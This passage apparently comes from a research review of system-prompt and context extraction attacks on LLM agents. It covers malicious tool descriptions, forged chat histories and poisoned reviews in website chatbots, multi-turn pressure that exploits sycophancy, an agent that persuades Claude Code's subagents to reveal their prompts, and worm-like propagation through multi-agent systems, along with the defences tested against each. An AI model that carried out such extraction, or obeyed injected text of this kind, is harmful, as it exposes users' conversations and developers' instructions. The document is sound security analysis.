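Agents selected the malicious tool less often when users differed from the simulated ones. Jia and colleagues tested the attack on 100 users from a different collection, ToolAlpaca, covering subjects that were not in training, such as animals, photography and shopping. Agents selected the tool in 83% of cases when it targeted the user's message, 74% when it targeted the conversation and 70% when it targeted the tool list. The agents that selected it disclosed about as much as before, and the share of tool names they disclosed rose to 87%.

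The tools also worked on models that Jia and colleagues had not used in training. GPT-4.1 selected them in 56% to 65% of cases, depending on the target, and GPT-5.1 in 67% to 85%. Both models selected the tools less often than Qwen-3-8B, but when they did, they leaked more of the conversation (a match of about 0.9) and more of the tool list (87% and 84% of the names).

Jia and colleagues suggest that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow tool descriptions more closely. This fits the fuller arguments, but more capable models do not always choose the malicious tool more often. The smaller GPT-5-mini chose the tool aimed at the user's message in 81% of cases, compared with 71% for GPT-5.1.

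Jia and colleagues ran one test on a real product, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, using tools designed to collect the agent's memory of earlier exchanges. Claude Code selected the malicious tool in 22 of 100 tasks, and in those tasks the match was 0.77. The low selection rate doesn't establish that Claude resists the attack better than other models. Claude Code had 20 tools, while the simulated users in training had at most five ordinary ones, and they found elsewhere that the attack weakens as the number of ordinary tools grows. Still, 22% is a high rate for a tool developed against only a small open-weight model.

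### Why the two rates have to be multiplied

Suppose the weather company adds a field for background information, and the bicycle shop's agent calls the tool in 60 of every 100 tasks. In half of those 60 calls, it writes its hidden context into the field. The context therefore leaks in 30 tasks:

leak rate = share of tasks in which the agent selects the tool × share of those calls that contain the context = 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30

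A tester who forces the agent to call the tool every time would report 50%, assuming the agent fills in the field the same way as when it chooses the tool itself. A tester who counts only how often the agent selects the tool would report 60%. The shop's actual risk is 30%, and a shop that never installs the tool has no risk from it.

Published results show that one of these figures can be misleading without the other. *Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used a tool description to make agents add one more call after finishing a task. This call was meant to pass on the user's request, the name of the service that handled it, the service's answer and the agent's reply. In tasks on GitHub with GPT-4o, the agent made the extra call 62.64% of the time, and those calls had an average of 94.80% of the items right. Multiplying the two rates gives about 59% of the items passed on correctly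 across all tasks.

Combined Attack, adapted to the same test, produced the call in only 4.32% of tasks but got 85.23% of the items right when it did. It therefore collected less than 4% of the items overall, although the two attacks look almost equally dangerous if accuracy is measured only on completed calls.

The same calculation shows clearer differences between the attacks in the ContextLeak comparison. Across all users, ContextLeak recovered about 56% of the tool names, JudgeDeceiver 30% and ToolHijacker 20%.

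### What the results imply for system prompts

The tool list was the closest ContextLeak came to a system prompt. It is usually part of the same hidden context, as Anthropic's *Define tools* confirms for its own API. But Jia and colleagues measured only the tools' names, which reveal little about a developer's rules. In their scenario the user had installed the tools and could already know what they were, so the leak harmed the user's privacy more than the developer's secrecy.

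An attacker who wanted the system prompt would face much the same problem in getting the agent to select the tool. Getting the agent to put the prompt in the tool's input field could be harder, because a tool has a more plausible need for the user's request or the earlier conversation than for the developer's rules. Developers may also instruct the model to keep those rules private, and Jia and colleagues describe no such instruction in their simulated contexts.

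ToolLeak shows that this obstacle can be overcome, because several models wrote system prompts into a tool's arguments. However, Xie and colleagues could direct the agent to their tool and retry when an attempt failed. Together, the two studies make it likely that a malicious tool could collect some strangers' system prompts. Neither study estimates how often this would happen, and ContextLeak's figures for messages and conversations are a poor guide.

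The attack would also be a roundabout way to get the prompt of a mass-market product, because an attacker can extract it from their own copy. Planting a tool with strangers makes more sense when the attacker has no copy to experiment on, such as when a company writes private instructions for an agent only its staff can use.

### How the defences fared

Jia and colleagues tested three versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist prompt injection. They measured how often each version selected the malicious tool. To check how much the training impaired normal tool use, they also gave each version ordinary tasks with no malicious tools, recorded how often it chose the right tool, and had GPT-4o grade its tool-call arguments from 1 to 10.

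| Model | Malicious tool selected: message / conversation / tool list | Right tool in ordinary tasks | Quality of arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 43% / 67% / 34% | 18% | 3.55 |
| StruQ | 8% / 6% / 9% | 15% | 2.83 |
| SecAlign | 10% / 6% / 9% | 17% | 2.57 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 42% / 68% / 33% | 17% | 3.30 |

StruQ and SecAlign greatly reduced how often models chose malicious tools, while Meta-SecAlign made almost no difference. Jia and colleagues attribute the first two results mainly to the models having become worse at calling tools. The figures only partly support this explanation. The arguments in the tool calls did get worse, but SecAlign cut the selection of malicious tools by at least 25 percentage points and the selection of the right tool by only one point.

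The larger problem is that the unprotected model chose the right tool in only 18% of ordinary tasks, so it had little ability to lose. Qwen-3.5-9B, a more capable model of similar size, chose correctly in 58%. The experiment therefore can't show how much the same training would harm a model accurate enough to deploy.

Jia and colleagues also tested whether detectors could catch the malicious tools before installation. They ran 200 malicious and 200 benign tool descriptions through four detectors, including MCPScan, which Ant Group built for MCP tools. The detectors wrongly flagged at most 2% of the benign tools, but they missed 97% to 100% of the malicious ones.

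Stricter detection can flag too many honest tools. Hu and colleagues ran their logging descriptions through a detector that looks for instructions inside text. It flagged 91% of them, but also 85.53% of honest descriptions, so a platform that relied on it would reject most legitimate tools. Honest descriptions often include instructions on when and how to use a tool, so a detector that treats instructions as suspicious has little basis for distinguishing them from malicious ones.

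MCPScan can also inspect a tool's code, but the code in Jia and colleagues' test was a harmless placeholder. A working version on the user's computer would need code to send the text out, which a scanner could detect. The MalTool experiments suggest that scanning code would help only somewhat, because the scanners tested missed many malicious tools and flagged many harmless ones. When the tool runs on its author's server, the platform may have no code to inspect.

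Another option is to check a tool call's arguments before sending them. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that applications show users a tool's inputs first. This would not stop ToolLeak, where the user is the attacker, but a victim of ContextLeak might notice their whole conversation in a weather tool's input. Jia and colleagues mention automatic checks as a possible defence but did not test them. Such a filter would have to let through the parts of the context that legitimate tools need and block the rest.

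## Forged conversation history and scraped text in website chatbots

On many websites, visitors can change what the chatbot reads by altering the conversation record or posting a product review. Neither method requires installing anything, whereas a malicious tool can reach an agent only after someone has installed it.

Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) studied both routes in *When AI Meets the Web*, a paper accepted for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They examined 17 plugins that add a chatbot to a website, unlike ChatGPT's plugins, which are tools that the model calls. Seven work only with WordPress, the leading software for building websites, and ten are commercial products that work with any site.

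The researchers searched for the plugins' code in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to find out who used them. They found it on 10,417 sites in August 2024 and 17,474 in April 2025. These counts overstate the number of working chatbots, since only 125 of the 200 sites they checked by hand had one that answered questions. The typical customers are small businesses, but the list also includes local governments, universities and international airports.

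### How a website chatbot gets its context

When a visitor types a question into the chat window, the browser sends it to a server. The WordPress plugins use the website's own server, while the commercial ones use the plugin company's. The server acts as a harness, adding the site's system prompt and any relevant text from the site, then calling a model from a company such as OpenAI.

The model keeps no memory between calls, so each call has to include the earlier conversation. Nine of the plugins keep that record on a server or in a continuous connection between browser and server. The other eight store it in the visitor's browser, which sends some or all of it back with every new question.

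Visitors control their own browsers, so they can edit a request before sending it. None of the eight plugins checked whether the conversation history in the request matched what the visitor and the chatbot had written. About 8,000 of the sites in the August 2024 count used one of these plugins.

### Turns that never took place

Each message in the history is labeled "system", "user", "tool" or "assistant", with "assistant" marking the model's own replies. Visitors should be able to write only under the "user" label.

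Suppose the bicycle shop runs one of the eight plugins, and its chatbot refuses to tell a visitor about the 20% discount rule. The visitor can edit the next request to include a fake earlier reply in which the chatbot agrees to disclose its instructions. Seven of the eight plugins also let the visitor insert a message under the system label, as though the shop had written it. The server adds the real system prompt and sends everything to the model.

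The instruction hierarchy gives a false system message its authority. Under it, a model has reason to refuse a visitor's demand labeled as a user message, but the same demand labeled as a system message looks like a further instruction from the developer, with the same rank as the original ones. Kaya and colleagues add that training did not cover this kind of input. Models learned to refuse users who try to override the system prompt, and the attacker avoids that refusal by changing one label.

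A false assistant message, which doesn't carry the developer's authority, probably works because a model tends to continue in line with what it appears to have written before and has no other record to check the history against. *Wild Chatbots*, a poster by Landerer, Martinez and colleagues from an earlier stage of the project, compares the technique to putting words into the chatbot's mouth.

Site owners had little chance of noticing the forged messages because none of the eight plugins showed them in the owner's dashboard. The dashboards still displayed the chatbot's original greeting even when the attacker had deleted or replaced it.

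### Extraction from 300 live websites

Kaya and colleagues used the flaw to collect system prompts from 300 randomly chosen sites running the most widely used plugin in the study, which the paper identifies only by a number. On each site, they first asked for the system prompt in an ordinary user message, then tried forged messages stating that the chatbot was undergoing maintenance and should disclose its instructions to a developer.

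The ordinary request succeeded on 1% of the sites, the forged system message on 56%, and the forged assistant message on 55%. The two forged messages did not always work on the same sites. Altogether, 219 chatbots, or 73%, revealed their prompts in response to at least one attempt.

The rise from 1% to 56% exaggerates the effect of forging, because the forged messages were also worded more persuasively than the plain request. The researchers also had no actual system prompts to compare with the replies. They counted a leak when a reply contained at least three sentences that read like a system prompt, with features such as commands addressed to the model or a role for it to play, so a prompt the model had invented could count as a leak.

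Most of the recovered prompts were probably genuine, though. In 76% of them, more than four fifths of the text matched a template that the plugin's developer offered to site owners, and 31% were exact copies. A model is unlikely to have made up the same wording by chance.

The overlap also limits the damage, because an attacker who extracts a standard template learns little about the business behind it. Site owners had mostly added a name for the chatbot, contact details or a preferred tone, and Kaya and colleagues found nothing sensitive in these changes. Four of the 17 plugins exposed the owner's system prompt in plain text, so attackers on sites using them did not have to deceive the model to get it.

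### The same text under three labels

To separate the effect of a message's role label from the effect of its wording, Kaya and colleagues built a simulated chatbot that sold water bottles. They put the same attack text in a user message, a forged assistant message or a forged system message. Because they had written the chatbot's system prompt, they could search its replies for parts of the real text.

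They used three system prompts modelled on those from the live sites. The first gave the chatbot a sales role but set no strict limits on unrelated tasks. The second was "hardened", with orders not to divulge data or leave its role. The third was the hardened prompt with an explicit ban on coding. They tested 11 models and ran every combination ten times:

- OpenAI: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini
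- Anthropic: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4
- Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Only OpenAI's models accept additional system messages during a conversation, so the researchers could not test forged system messages on the other models. The table shows the share of runs in which the chatbot leaked its system prompt, with results for the two hardened prompts combined.

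| Models | System prompt | User message | Forged assistant message | Forged system message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Basic | 12% | 34% | 54% |
| OpenAI | Hardened | 0% | 29% | 60% |
| Anthropic | Basic | 0% | 33% | not possible |
| Anthropic | Hardened | 0% | 0% | not possible |
| Google | Basic | 83% | 60% | not possible |
| Google | Hardened | 2% | 98% | not possible |

Across all models and prompts, the same attack text succeeded in 10% of runs when it was in the user's message and 40% when it was in a forged assistant message, so the message's label affects the success rate. Kaya and colleagues give about 30% for forged assistant messages in their discussion, but that figure fits only OpenAI's models.

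Hardening the system prompt protected it well against extraction attempts in the user's message, which succeeded in one of 220 runs. Hardening made no difference on average against forged assistant messages, and 88 of 220 runs leaked the prompt. A developer who tested a hardened chatbot only by typing into the chat window would have concluded that the prompt was safe.

Forging a label usually helps the attacker, but the benefit varies widely between models. GPT-4.1 leaked its prompt in every run with a forged message of either kind, while o4-mini never leaked. Forged system messages never worked on GPT-4.1-mini, yet with the basic prompt it leaked in response to the user's message in six runs out of ten. Google's models, given the basic prompt, also leaked more often in response to the user's message than to a forged reply.

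The main experiment used one attack text, which the researchers picked from five candidates after trials on some of the models. Smaller tests with two other attack styles gave similar results. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current models would do.

### Attacks with other aims

Kaya and colleagues used the same set-up for two attacks unrelated to prompt extraction. In the first, which they call task hijacking, the attacker tried to use the sales chatbot as a free coding assistant. With the basic prompt, OpenAI's models wrote the requested program in 98% of runs after a forged system message and in none when the same text came from the user. An explicit ban on coding reduced the success rate of the forged message to 24%.

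According to the paper's abstract, forged histories made attacks three to eight times as effective. That range describes unintended behaviour in general, such as code generation, and does not measure prompt extraction.

In the second attack, tool hijacking, the chatbot had a tool that notified staff on Slack when visitors mentioned certain topics. The attacker tried to make it post a malicious link in a channel that the whole company could read. The attack succeeded in about 37% of runs when it was sent in the user's message, whichever system prompt the chatbot had. When the attacker forged assistant messages, it succeeded in 48% of runs with the basic prompt and about 70% with the hardened ones.

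A model's resistance to one of these attacks is a poor predictor of its resistance to another. Anthropic's models revealed their system prompts least often, but they misused the Slack tool in 88% of runs after a forged assistant message.

### Customer reviews in the chatbot's context

Many website chatbots need information from the site, such as product details and delivery terms. Fifteen of the plugins can collect this text with a scraper, a program that visits the site's pages and copies the visible text. When a visitor asks about a product, most of these plugins find the passages that best match the question and add them to the context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

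The scrapers copy the owner's product description and the customer reviews below it without recording who wrote which, so anyone who can post a review can add text to the model's context. A forged history affects only the attacker's own conversation, but a planted review stays in the chatbot's store of site text and can be retrieved whenever another visitor asks about that product.

Some plugins make the problem worse by giving scraped text high priority. Only one plugin placed the text under the tool label, which models are meant to trust least. Seven placed it under system, four under assistant and three under user. On a site using one of those seven, a stranger's review can reach the model with the same priority as the owner's instructions.

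To see how many shops had already exposed their chatbots, Kaya and colleagues randomly sampled 100 e-commerce sites that used the most popular plugin. Forty-one accepted reviews or comments, and 36 of those displayed them on product pages. They asked each of the 36 sites' chatbots about particular customers' complaints, and 13 answered with details from the reviews.

Outsiders' text demonstrably reached the chatbot in 13% of the sampled shops. The researchers planted none of it, and the figure doesn't mean that anyone had attacked the shops. The true share may be higher, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and several chatbots refused to discuss customers. But the sample of 100 shops was small, and all of them used the same plugin, so the figure may not apply to the other 16 plugins. Landerer and colleagues had earlier found one apparent case of poisoned content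 and two sites at risk among 28, but their poster gives no details of the case.

Kaya and colleagues tested planted reviews on the simulated chatbot, with the same 11 models. An innocent visitor asked about a bottle, and the retrieved text included a comment telling the chatbot to search the web for a competing brand and show the results. Across all settings, the attack succeeded in about 34% of runs when the plugin added the scraped text to the end of the system prompt, and in about 9% when it used the tool label. Some of the more capable models did worst when the scraped text was in the system prompt. With the basic prompt and no tags around that text, o4-mini followed the comment in all ten runs and Claude Sonnet 4 in nine, while GPT-4o-mini never did.

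This experiment measured tool misuse, and the study did not try to extract a system prompt through a review. A prompt leaked to another visitor would appear in that visitor's chat, so an attacker who wanted to read it could post the review and then ask the chatbot about the product themselves. On sites that give scraped text the system label, the review might have much of the advantage of a forged system message. The results for forged messages make such an attack plausible, but its success rate is unknown.

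### Why checking the history repairs only the first weakness

A plugin can prevent forged history by keeping the conversation on its own server and accepting only the newest message from the browser. Alternatively, the server can digitally sign each genuine message with a key that the visitor doesn't have. If the visitor alters a message or invents one, the signature will be wrong or missing, and the server can reject the request.

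A chatbot's server has to verify every message in the conversation, including earlier ones. *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) describes a chatbot run by the train company Eurostar. The chatbot signed messages once they had passed a content filter, but its server verified only the newest signature. Ross Donald, of the security firm Pen Test Partners, sent a harmless new message along with an altered earlier one and got the chatbot to reveal its system prompt and the name of the underlying model.

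Eurostar has since fixed the flaws. The company says the chatbot never had access to customer accounts, according to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*. A critical post, *Eurostar chatbot analysis*, argues that the findings shouldn't be called vulnerabilities, because Donald didn't demonstrate access to other people's data or any unauthorised actions. That is a fair point about the danger to customers, but an altered history still got past the filter and exposed unpublished instructions.

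Even a complete check does not limit what the visitor can write in the newest message. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) explains that an attacker can imitate earlier turns inside an ordinary user message, and that a model may treat the imitation as real history because it processes the history and the message as one text. The imitation still has the user label, so it carries less authority than a forged system message. The check also cannot stop a visitor from persuading the chatbot over several genuine turns.

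Checking the conversation history doesn't protect against planted reviews. A signature can show that nobody has changed a text since the server signed it, but the plugin's own scraper fetches the review exactly as the customer wrote it. The attack works because the plugin presents the customer's words as the site owner's. To prevent this, the plugin has to track who wrote each passage and either give outsiders' text lower priority or leave it out.

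Kaya and colleagues built a prototype called UGCBuster. Reviews usually sit in particular sections of a page's code, and the program uses a language model to find those sections from clues such as usernames and dates. On three pages from each of ten shops, it found the right sections, wrongly flagged only one other, and cost about five cents a page. Owners can exclude the reviews it finds, but their chatbots can then no longer tell shoppers what other customers thought of a product.

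Owners who want to keep reviews can have the plugin use the tool label and put the scraped text inside tags. Both measures lowered the average success rate of attacks, but neither stopped them. With a hardened system prompt and the tool label, 5% to 10% of attacks still worked. The researchers also had a language model add warnings against hijacking to each tool's instructions, which reduced successful attacks by 40% to 75%. The conference's reviewers cautioned that nobody had tested these defences against attackers who adapt to them.

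### How the vendors responded

Kaya and colleagues reported the forged-history flaw to the makers of all eight plugins in October 2024. Four replied within three days. The maker of the most popular plugin moved the conversation history to its server by December and gave customers stronger prompt templates. That plugin ran on about half of the 8,000 affected sites, so this repair had a larger effect than all the other responses combined.

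The maker of the second most popular plugin acknowledged the problem but said some customers' workflows depended on modifying messages. It left the flaw in place but made the plugin log a warning when it detects a forged message. The other six had not fixed the flaw by the time the paper appeared, although one had promptly stopped exposing system prompts in plain text.

Eurostar reacted more slowly than the makers that replied. Willing reports that Eurostar left Donald's first message, sent in June 2025, unanswered for weeks and later suggested that the researchers were attempting blackmail.

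Kaya and colleagues also warned the makers of the two most popular plugins about the risk from scraped reviews. Neither had acted when the paper appeared, and their plugins ran on about 6,400 of the 10,417 sites in the original count.

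## Extraction over several turns and through other agents

Visitors who can't forge earlier turns can still hold a real conversation and try again after a refusal. If the product has several agents, a visitor's message may pass from one agent to the next and collect instructions along the way. A test that sends one message to one model covers neither case.

### What a second message added

In *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions*, Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of a second message on ten models in March 2024. They built an assistant that answered questions about news, finance, law and medicine. Its prompt contained instructions and two documents relevant to the question.

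In the first message, the attacker asked an ordinary question and added a request for the text of the prompt. In the second, the attacker claimed that the model had forgotten to reveal the prompt as directed, and repeated the request. This claim exploits sycophancy, the tendency of models to give way when a user challenges them.

The average success rate rose from 17.7% after the first message to 86.2% after the second. Gemini 1.0 Pro only went from 28.7% to 43.2%, but GPT-4 went from 1.6%, the lowest of the ten models, to 99.9%, tied for the highest. A tester who stopped after one message would therefore have ranked GPT-4 the safest.

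These figures count a leak of either the instructions or the documents. For the instructions alone, the rate rose from about 10% to 79% on the seven proprietary models and from about 6% to 78% on the three open ones. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, about a third of the leaks flagged after the first message were false alarms, compared with 4% after the second, so scoring errors don't explain the increase.

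To find out which part of the attack mattered, they ran four versions on a smaller sample:

| First message | Second message | Leaks after the second message |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | Challenge | 21.0% |
| Question only | Challenge and request | 57.5% |
| Question and request | Request | 47.2% |
| Question and request | Challenge and request | 86.5% |

In the second version, the attacker asked for the prompt only once, and the prompt leaked in 57.5% of cases. When the request came at the end of an ordinary question, the rate in the same sample was 17.5%. Much of the rise came from sending a more effective message, and the earlier failed attempt added about 29 percentage points. The first message may have been less effective because it gave the model something else to do. When the model didn't leak the prompt, it often answered the question and ignored the request.

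The same difference can make a defence look better than it is. In one test, a second model rewrote every user message before the assistant read it. On the proprietary models, this cut leaks after the first message from 17.1% to 0.3%, because the rewriting model could keep the question and drop the attack. The second message contained only the attack, and leaks after it fell only from 82.2% to 49.8%.

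All ten models are now obsolete, and the size of the increase may not apply to other attacks. *APort Vault* (2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on an agent that makes payments. At three of the benchmark's levels, a technique based on forged receipts caused one unauthorised transfer in 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 in 2,183 multi-turn attempts. The other techniques gained little or nothing from extra turns. These attacks aimed at payment fraud, not prompt extraction, but the result shows that one technique can account for most of an average increase.

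Agarwal and colleagues took both messages from prepared sets, so the second did not depend on the model's reply. Nayan and colleagues point out that an attacker can also read each reply and revise the next message.

### Claude Code and its subagents

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave that work to an AI agent. They first experimented on Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Code can hand parts of a job to subagents, which have their own system prompts. For instance, one subagent explores a project's files but may not change them, and another runs commands.

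The researchers told Claude Code that they wanted to compare its system prompt with those of its subagents, and asked to see its own first. It disclosed the prompt immediately. When it forwarded the request to the subagents, they refused. The researchers then instructed Claude Code to use an extraction strategy, and it persuaded the subagents to disclose their prompts too.

The paper's introduction gives the length of Claude Code's own instructions as 6,973 tokens, but according to a breakdown in the appendix, that is the total for five agents, and the main agent's prompt had 1,707. The paper is also inconsistent about how much persuasion the subagents needed. The introduction describes refusals, but according to the appendix, a single question inviting each agent to reflect on its instructions was enough.

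The recovered text was probably genuine. Others had already obtained Claude Code's prompts by taking apart its published software package. Zheng and colleagues compared their version of the file-exploring subagent's prompt with the one from the package and found a semantic similarity of 0.94. The wording differed, but both versions contained the same restrictions and procedures.

The comparison also shows that anyone could get these prompts by downloading the package. Zheng and colleagues present the case as an example of what happens when developers don't explicitly enforce confidentiality. The case is better evidence that one agent can extract another's instructions on a user's behalf than that Claude Code's protections failed.

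### How the extracting agent chooses its next message

Zheng and colleagues then built JustAsk, a framework in which a coding agent tries to extract prompts from other models. They gave it 28 techniques they had designed by hand. Fourteen need only one message, such as asking for the prompt in an unusual format or claiming to be an auditor. The other 14 are sequences of messages. In one, the agent starts with a small request and gradually asks for more. In another, it first gets help with an unrelated task.

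The agent chooses a technique, writes a message suited to the target and reads the reply. It then records whether the attempt worked and chooses again. To decide which technique to try, it gives each one a score:

score = success rate so far + √2 × √(ln N ÷ n)

N is the total number of attempts so far, and n is the number that used this technique. The second term is larger for techniques the agent has rarely tried. Without it, the agent might keep repeating the first technique that worked and never find a better one.

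Suppose the agent has made eight attempts. Technique A worked in three of its six attempts, and technique B failed in both of its two. A scores 0.50 + 0.83 = 1.33, and B scores 0 + 1.44 = 1.44. The agent tries B again, because two failures are too few to rule it out.

The agent learns which techniques to use on a particular target, with a budget of 20 attempts. Zheng and colleagues call the framework "self-evolving", although its list of techniques never changes.

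They tested the value of this learning on Claude Sonnet 4, using a prompt they knew. After ten attempts, JustAsk's best result had a similarity of 0.889 to the original, compared with 0.867 for randomly chosen techniques and 0.801 for a plain request. After three attempts, the plain request was still ahead, at 0.801 to JustAsk's 0.756.

With three attempts, JustAsk also did worse than Raccoon, a fixed catalogue of handwritten requests, on DeepSeek V3 and Gemini Flash. The two tied on Claude Sonnet 4, and JustAsk did slightly better on GPT-4o (0.727 to 0.701). Adapting to the target seems to help mainly when the model resists and the attacker can make several attempts.

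### What 41 models disclosed

Zheng and colleagues ran JustAsk on 41 models available through OpenRouter in January 2026 and report success with all of them. Thirty-three responded to a single request to reflect on their own instructions. The other eight, including GPT-5.2-codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, needed several turns.

The researchers didn't have the original prompts for most of these models, so they checked whether different attempts produced similar answers. They compared answers from repeated uses of one technique, then answers from different techniques. They counted an extraction as a success if the average similarity was at least 0.7. A threshold of 0.80 would have reduced the success rate from 100% to 73.2%, and a threshold of 0.85 to 46.3%.

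Zheng and colleagues classed only Grok's prompt, 2% of those recovered, as a verbatim copy. Another 29% described specific rules and priorities in detail. The remaining 68% contained little more than the model's identity and general principles such as being helpful and avoiding harm.

Agreement between attempts is weak evidence for answers this general. A model can describe itself as helpful and harmless every time because of its training, whether or not a hidden prompt contains that description. Developers can also call a model through an API without a system prompt, so there may be no developer instructions to extract. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer.

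Zheng and colleagues defined success broadly enough to count a doubtful case with GPT-5.2-codex as an extraction. Over 11 turns, the extracting agent moved from general questions about AI design to asking for a complete set of guidelines, presented as a fictional example. The model filled in the template with text that may resemble its real instructions or may be the fiction that the agent requested.

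The table of full results also contradicts its caption. According to the caption, the researchers recorded agreement within one technique for only two models and agreement between techniques for 32, but the table gives both scores for all 41 models.

The results are more convincing where the original prompt is available for comparison. The prompt recovered from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to one published by its developer, xAI. JustAsk scored 0.872 on Google's Gemini CLI and 0.671 on OpenAI's Codex CLI, two coding agents whose prompts are in their public source code. Raccoon scored higher on Gemini CLI, at 0.919, but lower on Codex CLI, at 0.589.

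In tests with known prompts, agreement between attempts correlated with similarity to the original at 0.94. That supports using agreement to judge accuracy when a prompt is definitely present, but it can't show that one was present in all 41 cases. The study is good evidence that many models will describe how they are meant to behave, but much weaker evidence that they will disclose a complete system prompt.

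### A plain secrecy order and a list of known attacks

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether instructions in the system prompt could protect it. They gave four models system prompts whose text the researchers knew, with either no protection, one sentence against sharing the configuration, or a long warning. The long warning described the kinds of attack in JustAsk's list and told the model to refuse when it recognised one.

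| Model | No protection | Plain secrecy order | Attack descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

On average, the plain order reduced the semantic similarity between the recovered text and the real prompt by 6.0%, and the attack descriptions reduced it by 18.4%. With Claude Opus 4.5, the recovered text was slightly closer to the real prompt with the plain order than with no protection.

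The 18.4% is a relative reduction in a similarity score, not the share of attacks that the warning stopped. It may also overstate how well the warning would work against other techniques, since the warning covered the same ones that the attacker used.

On the other hand, the remaining scores may overstate the damage. Zheng and colleagues point out that similarity stayed above 0.5 in every case, and conclude that attackers could still extract substantial information. But the test prompts were mostly general principles and common refusals, so a model could give a fairly similar description of itself without revealing anything specific.

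Agarwal and colleagues had found a much larger effect from a secrecy instruction. In the proprietary models they tested, it reduced leaks after the second message from 82.2% to 32.0%, although it didn't help the open models. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since Agarwal and colleagues counted a leak only when the reply reproduced nearly all the wording of the instructions or documents, while Zheng and colleagues gave credit for similar meaning. A secrecy instruction could stop a model from copying its prompt without stopping it from describing the contents.

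### When the attacker sees only the last agent

With JustAsk, the attacker gets a reply from the model they are attacking, but a user of a multi-agent system may never see what most of its agents write. Suppose the bicycle shop splits its support agent into three. The first sorts the customer's question, the second applies the rules on bookings and discounts, and the third writes the reply. The 20% discount rule is in the second agent's system prompt, but the customer can write only to the first agent and read only the third's reply.

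*IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents MASLEAK, an attack that aims to recover every agent's system prompt, task instructions and tools, as well as the number of agents and the connections between them. The attacker knows only what the system is for, such as software development or financial advice. In the systems it targets, each agent sees only the output of the agents directly before it.

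A request for the system prompt could work on the first agent and still produce nothing useful, because the second agent might discard the leaked text as irrelevant to its task. MASLEAK's message therefore has three parts. The first is a request for the agent's name and instructions, and the second is a place to write them. The third is an instruction to copy the whole message into the agent's output, so that the next agent receives both the request and the text collected so far.

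Wang and colleagues compare this to a computer worm, which copies itself from machine to machine. Their request also includes a made-up entry for an agent that could plausibly work in the same system. The entry gives the real agents an example to follow and makes the request look more like part of their job.

The attacker sends several versions of the message and looks for text that appears in more than one result. This filters out some details that a model invented. On average, MASLEAK needs fewer than ten queries per system.

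### Reach, leak and survive

For MASLEAK to extract one agent's instructions, three things must happen:

1. The request reaches the agent.
2. The agent leaks its instructions.
3. The leaked text survives to the final output.

As with malicious tools, the probability of success is the product of the separate rates. Suppose an attacker's message reaches the bicycle shop's second agent in 90% of attempts. The agent writes out its rules in 80% of those cases, and the third agent includes them in the reply in 70% of the cases that remain:

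0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504

The customer therefore obtains the discount rule in about half of all attempts.

A more persuasive request would raise only the middle rate. If the second agent always leaked, the overall rate would be 0.9 × 1 × 0.7 = 0.63. In this example, the attacker gains more by making sure the text gets through the last agent intact. If it always did, the overall rate would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.72.

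Wang and colleagues used the equation to design their message but did not report the three rates separately. Two of their experiments still suggest that carrying the text mattered more than the wording of the request. Overall scores were between 0.74 and 0.77 whether people, a model or both wrote the requests. When the researchers removed the made-up entry, every measure of success fell below 0.35.

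### How MASLEAK performed

Wang and colleagues generated 810 multi-agent systems for software, finance and medicine. Each had three to six agents connected in one of five arrangements. The researchers tested the systems with four models and knew all the original prompts.

| Model | Similarity of system prompts | System prompts recovered word for word | Tools identified | Similarity of the connections |
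|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 72% | 57% | 0.90 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 0.78 | 60% | 71% | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.73 | 57% | 35% | 0.87 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.72 | 52% | 44% | 0.89 |

The word-for-word figures are the most informative, because a prompt counts as recovered only if the recovered text contains all of it, ignoring only punctuation. By this measure, MASLEAK recovered more than half the system prompts with every model. JustAsk's results on 41 models contain almost no verbatim text, but the two studies used different targets, so this doesn't show that MASLEAK is the stronger attack.

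The paper's abstract gives an average success rate of 87% for system prompts and task instructions. This appears to be the average of GPT-4o's similarity scores for the two, 0.853 and 0.890, rather than the share of prompts that MASLEAK recovered. GPT-4o was the most vulnerable of the four models.

Four older attacks had overall scores of 0.01 to 0.09, compared with 0.74 for MASLEAK, even though the researchers had added an instruction to pass the text along. None recovered a system prompt word for word. Wang and colleagues think the older attacks failed partly because they lacked the made-up entry suited to the system's field.

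MASLEAK's success depended heavily on how the agents were arranged. With GPT-4o, it recovered about 91% of system prompts word for word when each agent passed its output to one successor in a chain, compared with about 47% when the agents formed a tree or were connected at random. The attack also did well when the agents were densely connected, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra connections gave the message more ways to spread. Its success declined gradually as the number of agents increased from three to six.

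When the attack worked, the recovered text was usually accurate. For GPT-4o, the recovered system prompts had an average similarity of 0.991 to the originals in successful cases, or 0.853 including failures.

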